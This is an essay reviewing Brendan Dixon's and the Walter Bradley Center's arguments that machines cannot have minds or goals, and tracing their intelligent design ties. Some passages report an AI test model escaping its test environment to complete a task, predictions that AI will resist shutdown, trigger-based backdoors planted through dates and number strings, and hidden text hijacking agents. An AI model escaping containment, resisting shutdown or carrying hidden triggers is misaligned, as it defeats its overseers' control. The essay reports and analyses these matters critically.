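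His second argument against it is that babies are conscious before they learn anything, so consciousness can't come from learned patterns. He concludes that it must come from the arrangement of organic material, which machines lack. But a newborn's brain already has much structure and activity that it didn't learn. Perhaps consciousness comes from that organization, and perhaps something other than living tissue could have it. Many materialists think so. They hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Dixon doesn't discuss this view, called functionalism, though it is the main reason anyone expects a machine to have a mind.

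He then says it is hopeless to think a mind will emerge even in "organic brains." If so, either people have no minds or minds don't come from brains. Here he stops granting materialism for the sake of argument and assumes it is false.

Panpsychism holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Dixon has met two versions. In one, enough matter in one place adds up to a mind. In the other, the brain works like a receiver tuned to a consciousness that fills the universe. He replies that nobody has any evidence that a computer has the right arrangement of matter or could act as a receiver. He also remarks that every mind we have good evidence for comes with a brain. Both points are fair reasons to doubt that a machine has a mind, but they fall well short of showing that it couldn't have one.

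Dixon concludes that a machine without a mind can't have goals. He says desires and goals require a sense of self, and borrows Thomas Nagel's idea that there must be something it is like to be whoever has them. If he is right, a superhuman AI would have no goals to pursue at our expense.

Soares, who co-wrote the book under review, doesn't use "want" in that sense. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he used the example of a chess program (Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). A program that is very good at winning won't keep throwing away its queen, whether or not it cares about losing it. Soares thinks an AI that can finish long, difficult tasks will likewise hold on to resources and work around obstacles, including people who try to switch it off. He told Spencer Greenberg that it was "a bit confused" to think machines must be conscious to be dangerous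 (Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*).

Soares's evidence includes a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1. The model's task was to steal files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to start one of them. o1 found a way out of the test environment, started the server and added a command that retrieved the file. Mounk objected that o1 might simply have been following its instructions in an unexpected way. Soares called the episode "the very beginning" of goal-oriented behavior, so it is modest evidence for the drives he predicts. It is still the right kind of evidence, because the effect on the server didn't depend on whether o1 had a sense of self.

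Someone can reject the book's conclusion without sharing Dixon's view of minds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize the conclusion from inside the AI industry in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). To answer Soares, a critic has to show that capable systems won't behave as he expects, or that people could stop them if they did.

### General-purpose models and the apples

Dixon wrote in October 2025 that "there are no 'universal' AIs." A system that recognizes faces will fail at medical diagnosis, and he says engineers build, train and tune each application for one use. This is true of face recognition, but it was already a poor description of chatbots, and it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 even less. Dixon notes that OpenAI publishes several models, some trained for math or science contests, but a company can sell several general-purpose products. Soares treats generality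 as a matter of degree and says ChatGPT has much more of it than anything before it. Dixon's comparison with people is stronger for physical work, such as his example of cleaning up after breakfast, which no chatbot can do.

In December 2025 Dixon described a small experiment to Mind Matters readers. He told the latest ChatGPT that Sally has 122,291,744 apples, that Eddy has 9,264,852 oranges, and that Bobby has 3,745 more apples than Eddy. He asked how many apples Bobby has. ChatGPT added 3,745 to the number of Eddy's oranges and answered 9,268,597.

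The model added correctly, but its answer is wrong. Dixon never told it how many apples Eddy has, so the question has no definite answer. If Eddy has none, for example, Bobby has 3,745. The model should have said that information was missing or stated an assumption. Instead, it changed the problem so that Bobby had 3,745 more apples "than Eddy has oranges," and solved that. Dixon doesn't give the right answer or mention that the question has no definite one.

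He attributes the mistake to pattern-catching, which he says produces worse responses when a prompt strays from familiar patterns. That is plausible, since schoolbook problems almost always supply the numbers you need. But students have seen the same problems, and some of them would probably make the same mistake. In 2023, the economist Gary Smith reported a similar case, in which ChatGPT got a problem about dividing up pennies wrong. Shallit replied that this showed a failure of reasoning, not ignorance of what "pennies" means, and that he got a correct answer when he tried it himself.

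In *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times* (2026), a satirical guide to writing such pieces, Shallit advises critics to rely on a couple of anecdotes too vague for anyone to check. Dixon did better by printing the whole exchange, but one prompt tells us little about how often such mistakes happen.

### Recombining and creating

In 2024 Dixon called chatbots "regurgitation machines." He explained that developers add some randomness when a model picks its next word, which occasionally produces a combination we haven't seen. He said we then mistake surprise for creativity. Rolling a pair of sixes five times in a row is surprising too (the odds are about one in 60 million), but no one calls the dice creative. He added that models store what occurs most often, so they drift toward the average. He cited research in which poor writers gained more from AI help than good ones.

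Dixon is right that surprise isn't creativity. But randomness can't explain the mathematics of 2026, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November. The proof can't be an average of existing proofs either, because there weren't any. Dixon could still say, as Marks might, that the creativity belonged to the people involved.

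His account also leaves out part of how companies train these systems. Soares points out that after models learn to predict text, further training rewards them for solving problems. Even prediction can require more than copying. A nurse who records what happened after a dose of epinephrine only has to look at the patient, but a model predicting the next words of the note has to work out what the drug would do, or at least recall enough similar notes. A model trained this way isn't limited to the average of the people it learned from, though it isn't guaranteed to surpass them.

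### Misuse and blind trust

The last part of Dixon's review, in Mind Matters, is about people whom AI has already harmed. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself in April 2025, with what Dixon describes as ChatGPT's encouragement. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters because facial recognition software had matched him to a watch thief. He spent more than 30 hours in jail before police looked properly at the video. In April 2025, the same kind of software led to the arrest of Trevis Williams, who spent two days in jail although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect and had been 12 miles away. In May 2025, a California judge, Michael Wilner, imposed $31,000 in sanctions on two law firms whose AI-generated briefs cited cases that didn't exist. He wrote that one brief had nearly persuaded him.

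Dixon concludes from all of these cases that AI is a tool and the danger lies in how people use it. That fits the police and the lawyers, who trusted an output they could have checked, but it fits Raine's death less well. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager isn't doing what its makers or its user's family wanted, and "use it carefully" is poor advice for someone in that state.

Dixon accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring such harms in favor of an imaginary future. He is criticizing their book, but Soares raises the same kinds of cases in interviews. He told Mounk about a chatbot that discouraged a suicidal teenager from letting his parents find out, and he told Greenberg about invented case law. Soares argues that companies tried to prevent this behavior and couldn't, and he expects the same lack of control to be far more dangerous in a more capable system. He calls it silly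 to argue that AI is bad because it has done some harm.

Dixon and Soares explain the fake citations in much the same way. Dixon says models reproduce patterns without regard to truth. Soares suggests that a brief with invented cases looks more like a real brief than "I don't know" does, so a system that first learned to predict text tends to invent them. They disagree about what will happen as the systems become more capable.

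Present harms can't settle that disagreement. Wrongful arrests in Detroit are a good reason to restrict facial recognition, but they have no bearing on whether a superhuman AI would be safe. Dixon might reply that attention is limited and real victims should come first. That is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it depends on how likely the future danger is, and Dixon dismisses that danger mainly because he believes machines have no minds.

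His December essay adds deliberate attacks to the list. By Dixon's account, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans used strings of numbers to give a model a preference for owls. Evans also used dates in prompts to switch a model from not wanting to kill people to adopting killing as its mission, though Dixon says the actual setup was "a bit more complex." Dixon worries that criminals could do something similar with text that people can't see, hidden in a document or fed to an AI agent during a task. The warning is sensible, but it fits poorly with his argument about goals. When he says that the model stopped not wanting to kill people, he is describing its behavior and doesn't think it had a self, which is how Soares uses "want."

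### What Dixon shares with secular critics

Much of this doesn't depend on any particular view of the mind. An atheist and a Baptist can agree that police should look at the video before they arrest someone, that lawyers should check their citations, and that hidden text could hijack an AI agent. Shallit, who thinks some language models understand things, agrees with Bergstrom and West that people shouldn't rely on the models without checking their output.

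Secular critics share Dixon's doubt that chatbots understand language. An article in Skeptic magazine says a chatbot no more understands its prompt than a printer feels grateful when it prints "thank you" on your receipt. Bergstrom and West say that when a language model is the author, "there is no mind there for a reader to glimpse." Dixon supports this view with the story of ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what people typed. Its inventor's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The story shows that people see minds where there are none, so fluent conversation is weak evidence of a mind, but the story doesn't show that no machine could have one.

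For that, Dixon needs something like the center's view that minds are more than physical. He relies on it when he says that a mind couldn't emerge even from a brain. Gary Marcus expects people to reach artificial general intelligence by another route, one that nobody has found yet. Complaints about tokens or correlations don't apply to that route, so Dixon probably relies on the center's view against Marcus too. His view that machines can't have minds would apply to that route only if general intelligence requires a mind. If general intelligence means the ability to do what people can do, he would still have to show that a mindless machine couldn't have it. Two months before he disagreed with Marcus, he wrote that nobody really understands what "artificial general intelligence" means, or knows if or when such a system will arrive.

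## The intelligent design ties and what critics make of them

The Discovery Institute opposed materialism long before it took an interest in AI. It began in 1990 as the Seattle branch of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and became independent in 1991. It set out its aims in a 1998 strategy paper known as the Wedge Document, which leaked in 1999. The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted the paper in a 2023 post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. The paper's first governing goal was "to defeat scientific materialism and its destructive moral, cultural and political legacies." The second was to replace materialistic explanations with the understanding that God created nature and human beings.

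The institute gave itself twenty years to make intelligent design the dominant perspective in science and to carry it into other fields, including psychology and philosophy. It failed, and in 2005 a federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design is not science and that public schools could not teach it alongside evolution. The twenty years ended in 2018, the year the Walter Bradley Center opened. That may be a coincidence, since the goals Coyne quotes don't mention computers. But AI matters to anyone who wants to defeat materialism, because a machine that could think would be good evidence that thinking is a physical process. Douglas Axe, who directed an intelligent design research group called the Biologic Institute, discussed "why confusion about AI feeds materialist worldviews" on The Science Dilemma Podcast, according to the episode notes.

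### The founders and the Baylor dispute

Marks, who directs the center and is editor-in-chief of the intelligent design journal *BIO-Complexity*, described how the center began in AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks*. When he came to Baylor, he made friends with Walter Bradley and Dembski, a leading intelligent design theorist. The three grew closer while Marks was fighting the university over a website, "a band of brothers in conflict you might say." Dembski later went into business, and he and Marks decided to start the center. "Bill funded the startup," Marks said, and the Discovery Institute's vice president, John West, helped them set it up. They named the center after Bradley, whose book the intelligent design movement prizes.

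The fight with Baylor was about intelligent design too. In April 2006 the university asked the LifeWorks Foundation, a small Seattle charity, for $15,000 to pay for Dembski to work as a researcher in Marks's lab, and the foundation sent $30,000. Dembski's earlier center at Baylor had divided the faculty until the university disbanded it in 2000. Briggs and Maalouf (2007), in *BU had role in Dembski return*, a report for Baylor's student newspaper, reconstructed what followed from emails and letters. Dembski arrived in November. On December 8 the dean of engineering, Ben Kelley, ended Dembski's appointment, and Baylor returned the money. The university said the grant had bypassed the usual academic review. Marks had named Dembski in the proposal and sent it to the research office, but he also wrote that their collaboration had been "stealth until others made it visible."

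Dembski (2007), in *Robert Marks's Evolutionary Informatics Lab*, announced in June that Marks had launched a website for a new lab studying how evolving systems use information. In July Marks discussed the work on a Discovery Institute podcast. WORLD's *Crisis averted* reports that a week later Kelley told him to disconnect the site "immediately" after complaints from unidentified people. Baylor described the removal as procedural, but Kelley's emails suggest that the subject mattered too. He warned that a perception that Baylor was pursuing "bogus" science could hurt people there. His warning supports Marks's complaint, though a university can reasonably care about what appears under its name. Marks hired a lawyer, moved the site to an outside server and kept his job.

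### Dixon, LifeWorks and the Biologic Institute

A man named Brendan Dixon ran LifeWorks. *Follow the money*, a 2007 post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog critical of intelligent design, identified him as a former Microsoft programmer who worked at the Biologic Institute. The Discovery Institute funded Biologic to look for evidence of design in living things. For years LifeWorks had mostly given modest sums to local charities. According to its tax forms, it gave away $980,000 in 2006, including $700,000 to the Discovery Institute's center for intelligent design.

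Dixon told Briggs and Maalouf that he had no affiliation with the Discovery Institute and gave to various organizations. His denial is hard to reconcile with his job at Biologic, though both institutes insisted that Biologic was a separate entity. He said he had met Marks socially, read a write-up of the research and found it interesting. The grant looked to The Panda's Thumb like an arrangement between friends. Donors can legitimately pay for work they like, but such a gift isn't evidence that independent reviewers thought well of the research.

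In 2008 Brendan W. Dixon of Biologic and two colleagues published a paper on Stylus, a program for experiments on protein evolution (Axe, Dixon and Lu (2008), in *Stylus*). Because real proteins are too complicated to simulate in full, the program uses written language as a stand-in. It mutates digital genes and scores the results by how closely they resemble Chinese characters. The Discovery Institute's podcast presented Stylus as a way to determine "what evolution can and cannot do" (ID the Future's *Modeling Evolution With Stylus* (2008)).

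The Mind Matters writer is very probably the same man. He has the same name and trade, he also worked at Microsoft, and his 2018 biography lists two earlier articles for the Discovery Institute's *Evolution News*. But his biographies don't mention LifeWorks, Biologic or Stylus, so the identification is circumstantial. If they are the same man, Dixon was giving money and work to intelligent design more than a decade before he wrote about AI for the center.

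Most of his early essays show little of this. The summaries in Mind Matters' *Brendan Dixon* are about biased data, chaotic systems and robotaxis that still needed a human on board. An exception is Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018), in which Dixon agreed with François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, that there will be no runaway explosion of machine intelligence, because intelligence depends on a body and a culture. Dixon then complained that Chollet never asked where minds and culture came from. He compared the problem to vision, in which even the sharpest eye is useless without nerves to carry its signals and a mind to interpret them. He also called superintelligent AI a replacement "god" for people uncomfortable with traditional theism.

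The point about eyes resembles a standard intelligent design argument, that a system whose parts are useless alone could not have evolved step by step. But simpler versions of an eye can be useful. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, has a light-sensitive spot and swims toward light. Chollet's argument doesn't depend on a designer, and Dixon could have agreed with it without going further.

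### Active information

Dembski and Marks connect evolution to computing through a measure they call active information. Let p be the chance that a blind search finds its target, and let q be the chance that an assisted search finds it. Then

active information = log₂(q/p)

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each up or down, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens it. If you guess once, your chance is 1 in 1,024. If a friend first tells you the correct positions of nine switches, your chance is 1 in 2. That is 512, or 2⁹, times as high, so the friend has supplied 9 bits, one for each switch revealed.

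The measure is useful for analyzing simulations. Richard Dawkins wrote a program that starts from random letters and evolves the phrase "methinks it is like a weasel." The phrase has 28 characters, including spaces, with 27 possibilities for each, so a blind guess has about 1 chance in 10⁴⁰ of matching it. A program that nearly always succeeds therefore has about 133 bits of active information.

Winston Ewert, who studied under Marks at Baylor, explains where those bits came from. Dawkins put the target phrase in the program and scored every attempt by its similarity to that phrase. Ewert found similar help in a program that evolved Steiner trees, which are the shortest networks connecting a set of points. Its author had overridden the random number of points and restricted where they could go. These are fair criticisms of the programs as models of evolution, though Dawkins offered his program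 only to show how much better cumulative selection does than blind chance. The same criticisms apply to Stylus, which has its Chinese characters built in.

The website of Marks's Evolutionary Informatics Lab makes the much bigger claim that evolution cannot generate the information it needs and "must instead draw on a source of external information." Dembski and Marks hold that this source is ultimately an intelligent designer, both for evolution and for computer programs. For similar reasons, Marks credits programmers with their programs' creativity.

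But the formula contains only two probabilities and doesn't identify what raised one above the other. Suppose you have no friend to help, but the lock clicks whenever you move a switch to the right position. You can try each switch in turn and soon open the lock, though nobody told you the combination. A locksmith made that lock, but nature gives feedback too. Birds eat fewer of the moths that blend into the bark, so the birds and the bark supply information about which colors work. A robot learning to walk gets information from its falls, so its programmers don't need to know in advance which movements will succeed. Training data is a better case for Dembski and Marks, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, though people also get much of what they know from other people.

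Dembski and Marks reply that useful feedback itself needs explaining. Their theorems show, roughly, that the more bits of information a search supplies, the less likely that search is to turn up by chance. In the lock example, a random hint about nine switches would be right only 1 time in 512, which cancels the benefit. This assumes that the hints are random, much as the No Free Lunch theorems average over every possible problem. But in nature, small changes often have small effects, so a moth that is nearly the right color survives nearly as well as one that matches exactly. Someone could still ask why the laws of nature allow this, but that question doesn't limit what evolution or a program can do under those laws.

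### Ewert's algorithmic mind

In August 2026 the Discovery Institute's podcast ran an interview with Ewert, taken from the center's own show (ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026)). He discussed his chapter in *Minding the Brain*, a collection that Marks co-edited. Ewert wrote the chapter before ChatGPT came out. He sets consciousness aside, because he thinks a computation can no more be conscious than the quadratic formula can. His argument is about solving problems:

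1. Any intellectual task amounts to asking whether some program would stop. You can put the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes in this form, for instance, just like the Riemann hypothesis.
2. People can answer some of these questions but not all, just like any algorithm, so human problem-solving is probably a very sophisticated algorithm.
3. No algorithm can correctly predict its own stopping in every case, so none can verify an algorithm as sophisticated as itself.
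4. Therefore an algorithm can only build something less sophisticated than itself.

If Ewert is right, AI can approach human intelligence but never pass it, and evolution could not have built the human mind gradually, so something more intelligent must have made us. Ewert says the original designer cannot be an algorithm, because that would require an endless chain of ever more intelligent algorithms. He finds this "very, very suggestive" of God.

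The argument fails at the last step, because building something doesn't require verifying it. A breeder can produce a faster horse without understanding its muscles, and natural selection works without anyone checking a brain before the animal uses it. Ewert says that to build a greater intelligence you must "somehow" know that each addition is correct. He doesn't explain why trying additions and keeping those that work wouldn't be enough.

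A variation on Turing's proof also contradicts the step directly. Suppose a halting detector never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. A program called Contrary uses the detector and does the opposite of what it predicts, or runs forever if it gives no answer. When the detector is asked whether Contrary stops when given its own text, either answer would be wrong, so the detector gives none and Contrary runs forever. Adding that fact to the detector makes it right about one more program and keeps all its earlier correct answers. A short program could make this change to any such detector, including its own. The improvement is tiny, but Ewert's argument rules out any improvement. He himself says earlier in the interview that you can always extend a halting detector by adding to it.

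He accepts that runaway growth in machine intelligence would refute him. He also agrees that people are smarter than current algorithms, citing mathematical proof as an example. Proofs that AI systems found in 2026 have made that example out of date. They don't refute his conclusion, because he compares abilities across all problems, and a machine could beat people at proofs while being worse at other things.

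Ewert and Marks disagree about how much of the mind is algorithmic. They agree about consciousness, which Ewert calls the strongest part of the case for something non-algorithmic in people. But Marks also says that creativity and understanding are beyond algorithms, while Ewert thinks an algorithm could do everything people do in mathematics and reasoning. According to Ewert, Penrose, whose arguments Marks echoes, also saw how hard it is to explain where such a sophisticated algorithm could have come from, and concluded that the mind must not be one. Ewert instead attributes the algorithm to God. His host remarked that he and the other contributors were winding up "in the same position" anyway.

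### Criticism of the institute and criticism of its arguments

In his post, Coyne described the institute's move into AI as a way to confirm human exceptionalism, and quoted the center's mission statement as evidence. He equated human exceptionalism with the existence of God, which is too quick, since an atheist could believe that living things differ in kind from machines. He also didn't discuss any of the center's arguments about minds. But he had good reason to see a religious purpose. Marks himself says that celebrating human exceptionality is one of the center's goals, and that it is "a given."

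Reactions on Peaceful Science, a forum on science and faith, were mixed when the center opened in 2018. The person who started the thread *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* used machine learning in biology, chemistry and medicine, and had friends in the intelligent design movement. The poster was pleased to see the institute move beyond "the anti-evolution drum they've been beating for 25 years," and hoped for a more constructive voice on a subject everyone cares about. But the center was also entering the poster's own field, which might lead to new disputes. Another participant, a donor to the institute, agreed that looking forward was better than being known for attacking something.

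Jeffrey Shallit has criticized the center's contributors both with and without reference to intelligent design. In *Yet Another Crappy Analysis of AI* (2023), he answered the economist Gary Smith's claim that a language model "has no idea what the words mean" without mentioning intelligent design. He asked ChatGPT whether a cow could fly over the moon, and then how one did so in "Hey Diddle Diddle." It replied that the rhyme is not meant literally. Shallit argued that understanding comes in degrees, and that a program has some if it defines words and uses them correctly.

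In 2014, Marks wrote that "we all agree" a picture of Mount Rushmore contains more information than one of Mount Fuji. On September 9 of that year, Shallit asked Marks for the calculation behind this claim. He asked again after three months, after six months and then every year, and by September 2021 he still had no reply.

The request was reasonable. On one standard definition, the information in a picture is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, so a picture of random static has more than either mountain. Marks needs a measure that gives credit for the presidents' faces, and active information doesn't work because it measures searches, not pictures. His silence doesn't prove that he has no such measure. One man's failure to reply is also weak evidence for Shallit's broader claim that such silence is typical of intelligent design advocates.

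### How much the affiliation matters

Religious motives don't make an argument false. Penrose reached his conclusion about minds without appealing to God, and the same objections apply when Marks echoes it. A reader can check Ewert's reasoning about halting detectors without knowing who funded the work. Marks should apply the same principle to atheists. He told AI and Faith that they confine their thinking to a box "outside of which is ideologically forbidden territory," but even if that were true of some atheists, it would not refute their arguments.

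The affiliation matters more when the evidence consists of selected examples. A magazine can report many chatbot failures accurately and still mislead readers about how often chatbots fail. The Walter Bradley Center treats human exceptionalism as settled, so its editors have little reason to look for cases that count against it. While he and his co-editors were still assembling *Minding the Brain*, Marks said that it "demonstrates we are more than computers made out of meat." The same caution applies to an AI company's list of its model's successes. In both cases, tests whose designers chose the questions before they knew the results are better evidence.

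The center publishes some disagreement. Marks's collection includes Ewert's argument that human reasoning is an algorithm, and Dixon has credited language models with solving the problem he couldn't solve at IBM. But Ewert concludes that people need a designer and that AI will never surpass them. The center would show more openness by publishing someone who thinks a machine could have a mind.

Some of the AI criticism it promotes does not depend on intelligent design. Smith's examples of chatbot errors would be no more or less convincing in another magazine. Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote a skeptical book on AI for Harvard University Press, argued at the Discovery Institute's COSM conference in 2021 that it is hard to get machines to understand a world they don't live in, Mind Matters reported. In *5 More Mistakes About AI*, Larson notes that the Oakland A's won baseball games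 with statistics that other teams ignored, but that such an edge lasts only until competitors catch up. Executives who expect AI to keep their company permanently ahead of rivals with the same software should take that point seriously, whatever they think about evolution. Larson's argument about understanding is also narrower than Marks's, because it would not rule out understanding in a robot that did live in the world.
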